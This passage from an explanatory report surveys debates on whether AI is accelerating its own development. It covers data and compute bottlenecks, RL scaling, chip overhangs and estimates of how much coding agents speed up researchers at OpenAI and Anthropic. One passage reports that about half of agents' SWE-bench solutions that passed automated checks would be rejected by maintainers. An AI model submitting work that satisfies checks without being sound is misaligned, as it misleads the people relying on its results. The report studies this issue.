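AI companies also need their chips to serve customers and train the next model, and their leaders argue over what is left. Lambert thinks this slows progress only slightly, but makes it unlikely that a company would let AI systems experiment on their own with billions of dollars' worth of chips. In 2025 he suggested a way to test his view. If AI research were speeding itself up, companies would put more of their chips into it, so a growing share going to customers would be a sign that it was not.

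Some of what Lambert wrote in 2025 now looks wrong. He saw no sign that language models would far outdo people in a narrow field, as DeepMind's AlphaGo had at the game of Go. In 2026 an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) treats mathematics as an exception. Lambert now accepts that designing and running experiments could soon go ten times as fast, but he doesn't accept this for forming hypotheses or building intuition. People would still need to understand the results, and he expects AI tools to make them only slightly better at that.

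This last bottleneck would disappear if an AI system could interpret its own results and choose a good next experiment, because research would no longer have to wait for people to understand the results. Researchers disagree about how soon that will happen. Lambert summarises a podcast in which John Schulman expected AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years. Charlie O'Neill expected it to take five to ten years, because of the difficulty of absorbing information and deciding what to try next.

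In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large groups of chips. He thinks this will make it much easier to try out ideas but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". He says a foundational breakthrough requiring real imagination would change his mind.

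The companies' own figures do not clearly contradict him. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, Lambert (2026) interviewed JS Denain of Epoch AI, whom he considers somewhat more inclined than himself to expect the faster scenarios. Denain was most struck by OpenAI's report that its researchers' spending on Codex, its coding agent, was doubling every month. He took this as a sign that they were getting a lot out of it, though some may just have switched from ChatGPT. He did not think the published measurements were strong evidence of an imminent, self-sustaining acceleration.

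### Whether AI could automate research before other jobs

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that by the time AI can fully automate research, it should already have visibly transformed much of the ordinary economy. Most stories about an intelligence explosion have the opposite order, with research automated first. Besides reasoning, which AI is good at, research requires managing long projects, working with other people, operating complicated programs and equipment, and making sense of images as well as text. An AI system that could do all of this could do most other jobs too.

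Epoch AI tested the idea on the job of medical scientist, using a US survey that breaks occupations down into tasks. It judged that reasoning alone would be enough for only six of the 14 tasks, such as writing articles and grant applications, and for only one of the five most important. Tasks that needed more than reasoning included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. Epoch AI adds that programmers have been automating parts of research for decades, with specialised software libraries and more recently with language models, and that the benefits have been "rather marginal".

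This argument is stronger for medicine than for AI research. Somebody who trains language models doesn't handle tissue samples and can do nearly all of the job at a computer. The remaining obstacles are managing long projects and keeping track of a lot of information, and AI companies are working hard on both. So far, AI has also improved much faster at some highly technical work than at many ordinary jobs. Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace his video editor. However, Greenblatt partly agrees with Epoch AI about the timing. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI would probably be able to do the video editor's job around the time it fully automates AI research.

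Epoch AI nevertheless thinks that automating work across the whole economy could make growth ten times as fast or more, partly because AI could then help build the chips and power plants that further progress requires. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher who stresses bottlenecks and whose median date for full automation is 2040, still gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, and the two agreed that this was not a huge difference.

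### The dispute over data from human experts

In his August 2026 debate with Greenblatt, Patel proposed a bottleneck that AI labour might not be able to remove. Since GPT-3, he said, an industry worth tens of billions of dollars had grown up to turn what experts do into worked examples and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. He thought this was a big part of why models had become so good at programming. If so, AIs doing research while confined to a data centre would soon run short of such material, especially for teaching a model to run a chip factory or get a bill through Congress. As evidence, Patel cited a report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize, a startup that builds practice tasks.

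Greenblatt replied that AI companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel answered that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP, but the economy would stop without it. Greenblatt pointed out that if spending is a poor guide to importance, the price of Mechanize is weak evidence too. Both points are sound. In Jones's model, too, a cheap input can limit everything else, so the test of how much experts matter is how much worse models would be without them.

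Greenblatt guessed that models would not be much worse without the last two doublings of expert data, because practice tasks had improved mainly for other reasons. Developers had learned which tasks to build, and AI systems now did much of the building. He suggested comparing a model trained after pretraining with today's methods and very few experts to one trained with 2024 methods and a great many experts. He expected the first to do quite well.

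Greenblatt also doubted that AI would need examples from every job. A company could train it on a huge variety of tasks that reward learning quickly from feedback, then let it learn the rest at work. He estimated that the best models could understand a large, unfamiliar codebase in an hour about as well as a person could in a few weeks, though not as well as someone who had worked on it for two years. Patel was not convinced that this would extend to politics or business, and compared using AI there to putting a bright new graduate in charge of negotiations with Iran. By the end, though, he thought Greenblatt had made a good case that a very large speedup was plausible.

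An experiment Patel ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, then changed how he saw the problem. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training methods and public collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. By November, Patel was stressing that the better data had come mostly from machine-learning researchers finding better ways to filter text and generate artificial text, which AI could take over. That work had not needed experts in other fields, so the large gain from data did not necessarily support his original worry. The experiment leaves much of the August dispute open, however, because it covered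 only pretraining, and companies use paid experts mostly in the later stages.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is the most thorough treatment of the worry that data will be a bottleneck. Developers can now improve their data by collecting what skilled people already know, but once AI is better than those people, it will have to create better examples from scratch, which is harder. New methods are also a problem, because current models can work with the Transformer thanks to the millions of posts and programs people have written about it, and nobody will have written anything about a design that an AI has just invented.

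Forethought expects both problems to slow an explosion without stopping it, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 9 and 7 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, and progress still accelerates. The conclusion would fail if good data became harder to make with every step. Forethought also accepts that a lack of data could delay full automation, since there is plenty of code to learn from but very few examples of good research taste.

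Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By November he thought that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He changed his mind mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 the leading models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later they were settling questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades, though they had shown little ability to generate deep new questions. Patel thinks this weakness will matter less in AI research, where companies care whether a method works and often don't need a theory of why.

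Cindy Wu objected that the hard part is choosing what to measure, since an AI can raise almost any score in ways that don't make it more intelligent. Patel responded with measures that he thinks would be hard to improve without real progress, including pretraining loss, how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that good learning methods tend to work far beyond the problem they were designed for, as happened with the Transformer, which was built for translation. Lambert's objection applies to pretraining loss, because he doubts that lowering it reliably makes a model more useful. It applies less to the video-game test, which measures how well a model learns something new.

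## The view that recent speed came largely from unused potential

Some people think the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 is weak evidence about what AI labour can do, because it came from an overhang of unused potential. AI companies had barely used reinforcement learning on language models, so they could scale it up thousands of times at little cost. They could also buy chips from factories that had been making chips for other purposes, and build better tools around the models they already had. If this is right, progress should slow when these opportunities run out, unless new ones replace them.

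### How RL compute caught up with pretraining

METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the AI completes at a given success rate. In 2025 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on LessWrong, suggested that time horizons had recently grown faster because companies were raising RL compute from almost nothing to the scale of pretraining compute, which they could do much faster than they could build data centres.

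Suppose a company spends 1 unit of compute on pretraining a model and a hundredth of a unit on RL. It then increases RL tenfold with each new model and leaves pretraining alone:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in RL adds almost nothing to the company's spending, but the last one raises it nearly tenfold. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may have reached the middle row in July 2025, when it launched Grok 4 with a chart suggesting that RL had used about as much compute as pretraining. Once a company reaches that point, its RL compute can grow only about as fast as its total supply of chips.

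Nesov estimated that if the boost from RL stopped soon, it would have moved the long-run trend in time horizons forward by less than a year. If a longer catch-up cut the doubling time from seven months to three and a half for two years, time horizons would end up about ten times as long as on the old trend, putting them two years ahead, and the lead would then stop growing.

Nesov expects the supply of chips to grow more slowly too. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), he argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's increase in pretraining compute would take until about 2050.

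OpenAI's recent progress fits the RL part of this view well. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from RL and other post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Companies can clearly gain a lot from RL, but we can't infer from this how much more they can gain by spending more on it.

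### Ord's estimate of what RL buys

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argues that RL compute yields surprisingly little improvement. He gives two reasons why reasoning models do so much better than the models they are built from. RL improves a model's answers at any given length, and it teaches the model to make good use of much longer reasoning. On a mock version of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, Ord attributed 4 percentage points of the gain to better answers at the same length and 45 points, or 92% of the total, to longer reasoning.

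RL deserves some credit for the 45 points as well, because the model could not have used the extra length without it. But the split does show a difference in costs, since a company pays for RL once and for longer reasoning every time somebody uses the model.

Ord then estimated what would happen if companies kept scaling RL. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's AIME scores, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute, the computing power a model uses to answer. Both covered roughly a hundredfold increase. A hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but a hundred times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since the RL line was about half as steep, Ord concluded that RL would need twice as many tenfold increases to achieve the same climb:

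100 × 100 = 10,000 times more RL compute to go from 20% to 80%

A strict reading of the chart gives a figure closer to 4,000 times, but a later chart for o3 supports the higher figure. It shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

Ord compared this with pretraining, where each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the compute of the one before. He estimated that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from one such generation. By October 2025, he thought, companies had already increased RL compute by roughly that much while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, that would mean replacing every chip with five data centres the size of the original.

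One reason for the poor returns may be that RL gives a model so little information. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction after every token (a word or part of a word). In RL on a long task, it may write a million tokens and then learn only whether it passed or failed. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that RL on tasks like this provides about a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining, and even less as tasks get longer. But this small amount of information can still be valuable, because a model can learn from RL how to do something that nobody has written down, which no amount of extra web text would teach it.

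Researchers have also tried to work out whether the gains from RL eventually level off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits them to an S-shaped curve, which *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the model's score after training with compute C, R₀ is its starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a model trained with a tenth of C_mid has made 9% of the possible gain. Successive tenfold increases in compute take it to 50%, then 91%, then only 99%.

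*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* finds that scores usually level off only far beyond the compute that most RL training uses, and that until then each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to the score. This is less reassuring for the leading companies, which use far more compute than most. But Nesov's argument doesn't depend on RL reaching a ceiling. If every equal gain takes ten times as much RL compute, the next gain requires only a small increase in the total compute budget when RL makes up 1% of it, but a very large increase when RL makes up half.

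### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the benefit of RL comes through longer reasoning, but argues that Ord overstates how long the extra cost will last. The cost of reaching a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, as companies train smaller models to imitate bigger ones, teach models to reason more concisely and buy better chips. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell by about two thirds. At the fastest rate in Epoch AI's range, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

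These figures may overstate the abilities of the smaller models, which tend to do better on tests than in real use. They also measure how quickly last year's abilities get cheaper, but a company trying to build a model better than any before it still has to pay the higher price. Falling costs therefore make it easier to use the gains RL has already produced, but they don't show that RL can keep producing more.

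Epoch AI's other objection is that Ord read his slopes off a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was such a small part of the budget. In one comparison, at much smaller scale, a better RL method more than doubled the slope. If a method did the same for Ord's curve, the climb from 20% to 80% would take about 100 times more RL compute instead of 10,000. Epoch AI also points out that RL lets models do some tasks they couldn't do before, however long they reasoned. This is evidence against the suggestion in *Slowdown After 2028* that RL may mostly bring out abilities the pretrained model already had.

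In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt raises a different problem with the idea that recent progress came from spending more on inference. He explains that an AI will naturally use more compute on a two-day job than on a two-hour one, just as a person would charge more for the longer job. He thinks the important measure is the AI's cost as a share of what a human would charge for the same work. The gains can continue if that share stays the same, but they can't continue for long if it keeps rising, because AI will eventually cost more than the people it could replace.

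METR's data mostly support him. On tasks at the limit of what they could usually manage, leading models cost about 3% as much as a human, and this share had not risen as models improved. But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, about half the measured progress came with higher spending on inference. The 3% figure also suggests some potential remains unused. Companies could spend about 30 times as much on each task before AI became as expensive as people, though they might not get much for the extra money.

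### Greenblatt's changing view of RL

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought that rapid scaling of RL might produce very fast progress, with time horizons reaching eight hours by August. This didn't happen. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Progress had been perhaps 50% faster than usual, but the data also fitted a single jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by a return to roughly the old pace.

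Some people told Greenblatt that the big jump was still to come, because companies had so far trained their models on poor practice tasks. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, he agreed that better tasks would help a great deal. A company could spend $1 billion on them, enough for a million tasks at $1,000 each. But companies had been improving their tasks all along, and he thought this had already driven much of the progress since late 2024. More improvement of the same kind would keep progress on trend, not raise it above trend.

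He gave a similar answer to people who said that companies were wasting compute on botched training runs and would leap ahead once they stopped. He doubted that fixing the mistakes would increase effective compute more than fourfold, which is about half a year of progress. Companies also keep moving to bigger runs and new data centres, so they keep making new mistakes.

Greenblatt later thought that 2025 had been especially fast, partly because RL offered easy gains and partly because AI was using up more of the gap between its own costs and human costs. He therefore expected 2026 to be a bit slower. By April 2026 he had changed that forecast, as he explained for Redwood Research. He still thought both causes were real, but now expected them to matter less than several other factors. For instance, he expected companies to use much more training compute, and he had found that the scaffolding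 overhang was larger than he had thought.

Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, divides up its work and prompts it to check its results. Greenblatt wrote a system that had AIs manage other AIs, and tried it on two very large programming projects with clear tests of success. With an hour or two of instructions from him and some reminders along the way, the AIs completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on the projects. Simpler scaffolding didn't get these results, so people using the same models with ordinary tools were missing some of what the models could do.

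However, Greenblatt attributes AIs' success on such projects mainly to their ability to run tests, see what fails and try again, rather than to scaffolding. When he gave his system an AI research task that experts had already worked on extensively, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It was bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and it wasted computing power. The scaffolding overhang may therefore be large for engineering and much smaller for research.

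### From spare chips to a shortage

Steve Newman describes a broader overhang in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Chipmakers could adapt these designs to AI and switch factories over from other products. There was plenty of digital text to train on, and most office work already happened on computers, where AI could take it over. Newman says the world's supply of AI computing power has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

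By the second quarter of 2026, demand was growing faster than supply. AI companies were tightening customers' usage limits, and rental prices for four-year-old H100 chips, which had been falling, had begun to rise sharply. Newman cites a forecast that AI would use more than half of the world's production of DRAM, a common type of memory chip, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. The usual view is that AI will be using most of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity by around 2030.

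Some of the thousandfold growth came from better chip designs and new factories rather than an overhang, and the industry can keep making those improvements. But taking over capacity from other products is a one-time gain, and the shortage is good evidence that much of that gain has already been made. Newman expects the shortage to slow progress without stopping it, partly because companies keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. He thinks that as the overhang runs out over the next few years, AI may compensate by helping to design chips, creating its own training data and speeding up research.

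### Whether new methods refill the stock

Pretraining started to improve much faster in 2026, when progress should have slowed if RL had been the last easy source of gains. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. It uses figures that OpenAI's chief scientist published in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

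This could still be an overhang, though of a different kind. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described Spud, its model of around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied everything its human researchers had learned in the meantime, and then used chips it had previously been unable to use well. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation has to do better. This account fits the facts unusually well because it explains why the loss fell so suddenly. It also implies that the loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up with its backlog.

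Even if all these gains are temporary, progress need not slow. Greenblatt argues that the steady trends in AI have always come from a series of separate advances, many of which looked exceptional to the people working on them. By his count, only about two in the last 20 years were big enough to break the trend: the success of large neural networks from 2012, and perhaps the pretraining of language models from 2018. The others helped keep progress going at its usual rate. RL may have arrived just in time to replace slowing gains from pretraining, and pretraining may now be making up for slowing gains from RL.

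However, refilling the stock of unused methods is not enough to speed up progress permanently. Suppose researchers discover new methods worth 1 unit of progress a year and have a stock of unused methods worth 2 units. If a company starts using 2 units a year, the stock shrinks by 1 unit a year and runs out after two years. Progress then falls back to 1 unit a year, however quickly the company can put new methods to use. To keep up the faster pace, researchers would have to discover methods twice as fast. People who defend the overhang view can therefore accept that new methods will keep arriving, as long as they doubt that the methods will arrive faster than before.

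### When AI labour uses up the overhang

AI labour could be helping to use up the overhang, in which case both would help explain the same progress. How much the two explanations overlap probably depends on the year. Newman says that AI tools weren't good enough to make a dramatic difference to research until recently, so they can't explain much of the jump from reasoning models in 2024 and early 2025. He thinks AI began to speed up its own development in 2026.

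Practice tasks for RL show how the overlap might grow. In 2025 Greenblatt thought AIs would struggle to build good ones mostly by themselves. He guessed that they would first need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours, which he expected in about three years. He also expected AIs to help people build practice tasks well before then, so any effect on progress would grow gradually. By his debate with Patel in August 2026, he was saying that AI systems did much of the building. Using RL more widely was a way to exploit an overhang, and AI labour was now helping companies do it.

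In cases like this, AI labour may affect when a gain arrives more than how large it is. Suppose OpenAI had a backlog of pretraining ideas worth a year of normal progress, and AI cut the time its staff needed to use them from twelve months to six. The company would get the whole gain six months early, and its progress would look very fast while it worked through the backlog. But its researchers already had these ideas, and the faster pace would last only if AI also helped find better ones.

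## How much faster AI makes researchers today

AI labour can speed up AI progress now only if it makes today's researchers more productive. The usual measure is uplift, or how many times faster people would have to work without AI to match their productivity with it. Nobody can observe uplift directly, because the same people can't work the same month both with and without AI. AI companies have instead published figures that are easier to collect, such as how long AI agents run, how often they finish a task and how much code people write. Estimating uplift from these figures requires assumptions, and the estimate depends heavily on them.

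### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents, AI systems that write, run and fix code on a person's instructions. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten was using more than $7,000 worth. Until June, the agents together ran for fewer hours than the research staff worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

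The 3.1 figure measures running time, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains. For each eight-hour day that a person works, agents run for a total of 24.8 hours, including agents running side by side and agents that other agents have started. An agent that spends six hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours fixing a serious bug, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI in effect quadrupled its research staff.

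OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. By then each researcher's agents were running for a combined average of 5.7 workdays per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) puts the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile it was $23,000 a day, about double September's figure. OpenAI warned that some of the increase may come from researchers switching to more expensive models, or from changes in how the models behave. The dollar figures are based on customer prices, which may overstate what OpenAI spends to run its own agents.

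The number of experiments researchers run is a more relevant measure. OpenAI found that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. However, its compute had also grown a lot, and researchers with more chips would run more experiments even without help from AI.

Falling demand for human help at OpenAI is a smaller piece of evidence, but it may be more telling. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests for help in one of the main support channels, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel where requests rose to make up the difference. People needed this work done and used to do it themselves, so agents were probably saving time rather than just adding activity.

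OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's division of AI research into deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the output.

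### How often agents succeed

In the September report, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents had done what researchers asked. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Over the previous six months, though, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

The November report estimates how often agents finish a task with no help at all. EconoTimes gives these figures:

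| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they asked agents to do. If researchers learned to stop giving agents tasks they couldn't do, the success rate would rise without the agents getting any better. But researchers had also been delegating longer and higher-level tasks over the year, which would tend to hide some of the improvement.

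The average also covers very different kinds of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the inference and serving code that runs a finished model for its users.

Doubling an agent's success rate can make it much more than twice as useful to a researcher. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes, and the researcher has to start again by hand if the agent fails. With a 25% success rate, the task takes about 2 hours and 35 minutes on average, so the researcher works only 1.2 times as fast as before. With a 46% success rate, the researcher works 1.5 times as fast, and with 79%, 3.1 times. Agents probably help more than this when success rates are low, because a failed attempt is often still useful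 and a hint may be enough to rescue it.

An automatic judge may also accept too much work. METR's *Notes* describes an experiment with SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI agents fix problems in real software projects. Maintainers of those projects would have rejected roughly half of the recent agents' solutions that passed the automatic checks. OpenAI's judge works differently, but it may also accept some work that a careful colleague would send back.

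Anthropic used a different measure when it reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August. According to The Rundown AI, Claude "leads" a task if it does most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one example, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired and tested it, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Anthropic weights each task by how long people would work on it, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Even a rapid rise in this share would not show how much more research gets done, because that depends on what people do with the time they save.

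A survey in OpenAI's November report comes closer to measuring uplift. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to have frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. If 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 without them, each person with agents is worth about 1.7 without. Uplift would be somewhat lower than 1.7, since 60 people working 1.7 times as fast would usually get more done than 100 at normal speed. Anyone who imagined falling back on older agents rather than none would have given too low an answer. People may also say they would give up more colleagues than they really would, which would make the estimate too high.

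### Kwa's argument from merged code

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day into the company's shared codebase as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. But Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that it probably means an uplift of more than two.

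He begins with a standard economic formula:

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, which is roughly the median of what people told him they found reasonable. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and that AI does nothing to speed up the rest of the job, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Researchers therefore produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else:

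uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This formula makes an assumption about how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If researchers can do little with more code until they have more ideas, the uplift should be smaller. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in the formula above. When σ is 0, code and other work are like left and right shoes, so more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is high, they are nearly interchangeable.

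Kwa therefore uses a more general formula, in which g is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding:

uplift = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but it has to fit the eightfold rise in code. If Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research, then

increase in code = g^σ / uplift^(σ−1)

For each value of σ, there is only one coding speed that makes the increase come out at eight:

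| σ | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to have merged eight times as much code. That speed frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend nearly all day coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough to explain the eightfold rise.

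This is partly luck, because the two effects cancel best when merged code increases by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and eight is close to that. If merged code rose twentyfold instead, values of σ between 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts from 3.4 to 6.0, so Kwa's method will become less precise if Anthropic's output keeps growing.

The table also bears on the argument that bottlenecks will keep the speedup modest. If σ were 0 and half of the job were not coding, researchers could never use more than twice as much code, however fast coding became. Kwa concludes from the eightfold rise that the bottleneck isn't that strict. He thinks σ is at least 0.5, because it's hard to believe that AI makes coding more than 23 times as fast or that Anthropic's staff spend less than 17% of their time on it. But as a reader of Kwa's post pointed out, the limit of two holds only if all the code people write is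 useful to them. If writing code takes almost no effort, they may write much more than is useful, and then the eightfold rise is weak evidence about σ.

### What the extra code is worth

Kwa drops the assumption that all code is alike. AI probably helps more with low-stakes code, such as a quick chart, than with code that could ruin an expensive training run. He supposes that if AI makes writing low-stakes code 27 times as fast, it makes writing high-stakes code only three times as fast, and that the two are poor substitutes for each other. If low-stakes code took up between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, the uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7.

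A bigger problem is that AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. Kwa's only figures on this come from a trial METR ran in early 2025. Ten of the developers finished some tasks with AI and some without, and wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is 4.4 times, and the uplift falls to around two.

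Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise. In the last quarter of 2025, when AI was writing most of the code, Anthropic's staff were already merging 2.5 times as much as they used to. This rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and eight times in the quarter after that. Newer models don't seem to write much wordier code than the ones before them, so most of that later growth should be real.

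People may also be writing code that does something new but barely useful. At METR, Kwa has seen colleagues redo a project's whole statistical method to check one result, or build an interactive diagram of how the project's tasks depend on each other, which nobody would have done without AI. People may also spend more time coding than is good for their research, because coding with AI is fun.

Redwood Research guesses that even if AI writes 90% of a company's code, its engineers may be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code of very low value. This can happen even at a well-run company, where developers are responsible for the quality of what they merge, because a careful reviewer may approve well-written code without asking whether anyone needs it.

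Kwa thinks these effects would have to be very large to bring uplift below two, and gives 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. He adds that AI surely helps with other parts of the job, and that making them even 1.3 times as fast would raise his first estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. His colleague Nate Rush agrees that an uplift of two is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measurement. Rush suggests that if the code is 1.5 times as long as before, and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in output may be nearer to 2.5 times. Kwa's first formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6. The economics is therefore the stronger half of Kwa's argument. The value of a line of code at Anthropic remains in doubt, and only Anthropic has the data to measure it.

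### What METR's trials and survey found

The usual way to avoid problems like these is a randomised trial. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks they needed to do on their own projects. METR then decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. AI made the developers about 20% slower, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. The developers used models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had little experience with AI tools, and worked on one task at a time, whereas many people now run several agents at once. The gap of 40 percentage points between how much the developers thought AI had sped them up and its measured effect is still relevant, because many later estimates rely on asking people how much AI helps them.

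METR ran another trial covering late 2025, but trials have become harder to do. According to Kwa, developers now want to use AI so much that METR could no longer measure uplift this way. Tasks also take longer without AI than with it, so a trial gets more expensive as AI gets better. If the developers who gain most from AI refuse to work without it, a trial of those who remain will underestimate uplift.

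In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders (METR, 2026). Their median estimate was that AI sped up the tasks they did by a factor of 3. METR also asked in three different ways how much AI increased the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR considers value the better guide to how much AI contributes to research.

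The respondents may still have overestimated how much AI helps them. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see published work from two of them and was confident that both were overstating the gain. METR's own staff gave lower figures than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

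Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Developers in the trial believed something similar at around the same time, and they were wrong. Their error is a good reason not to treat the survey's estimate of 2 for March 2026 as a measurement, though it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, because the two groups did different work.

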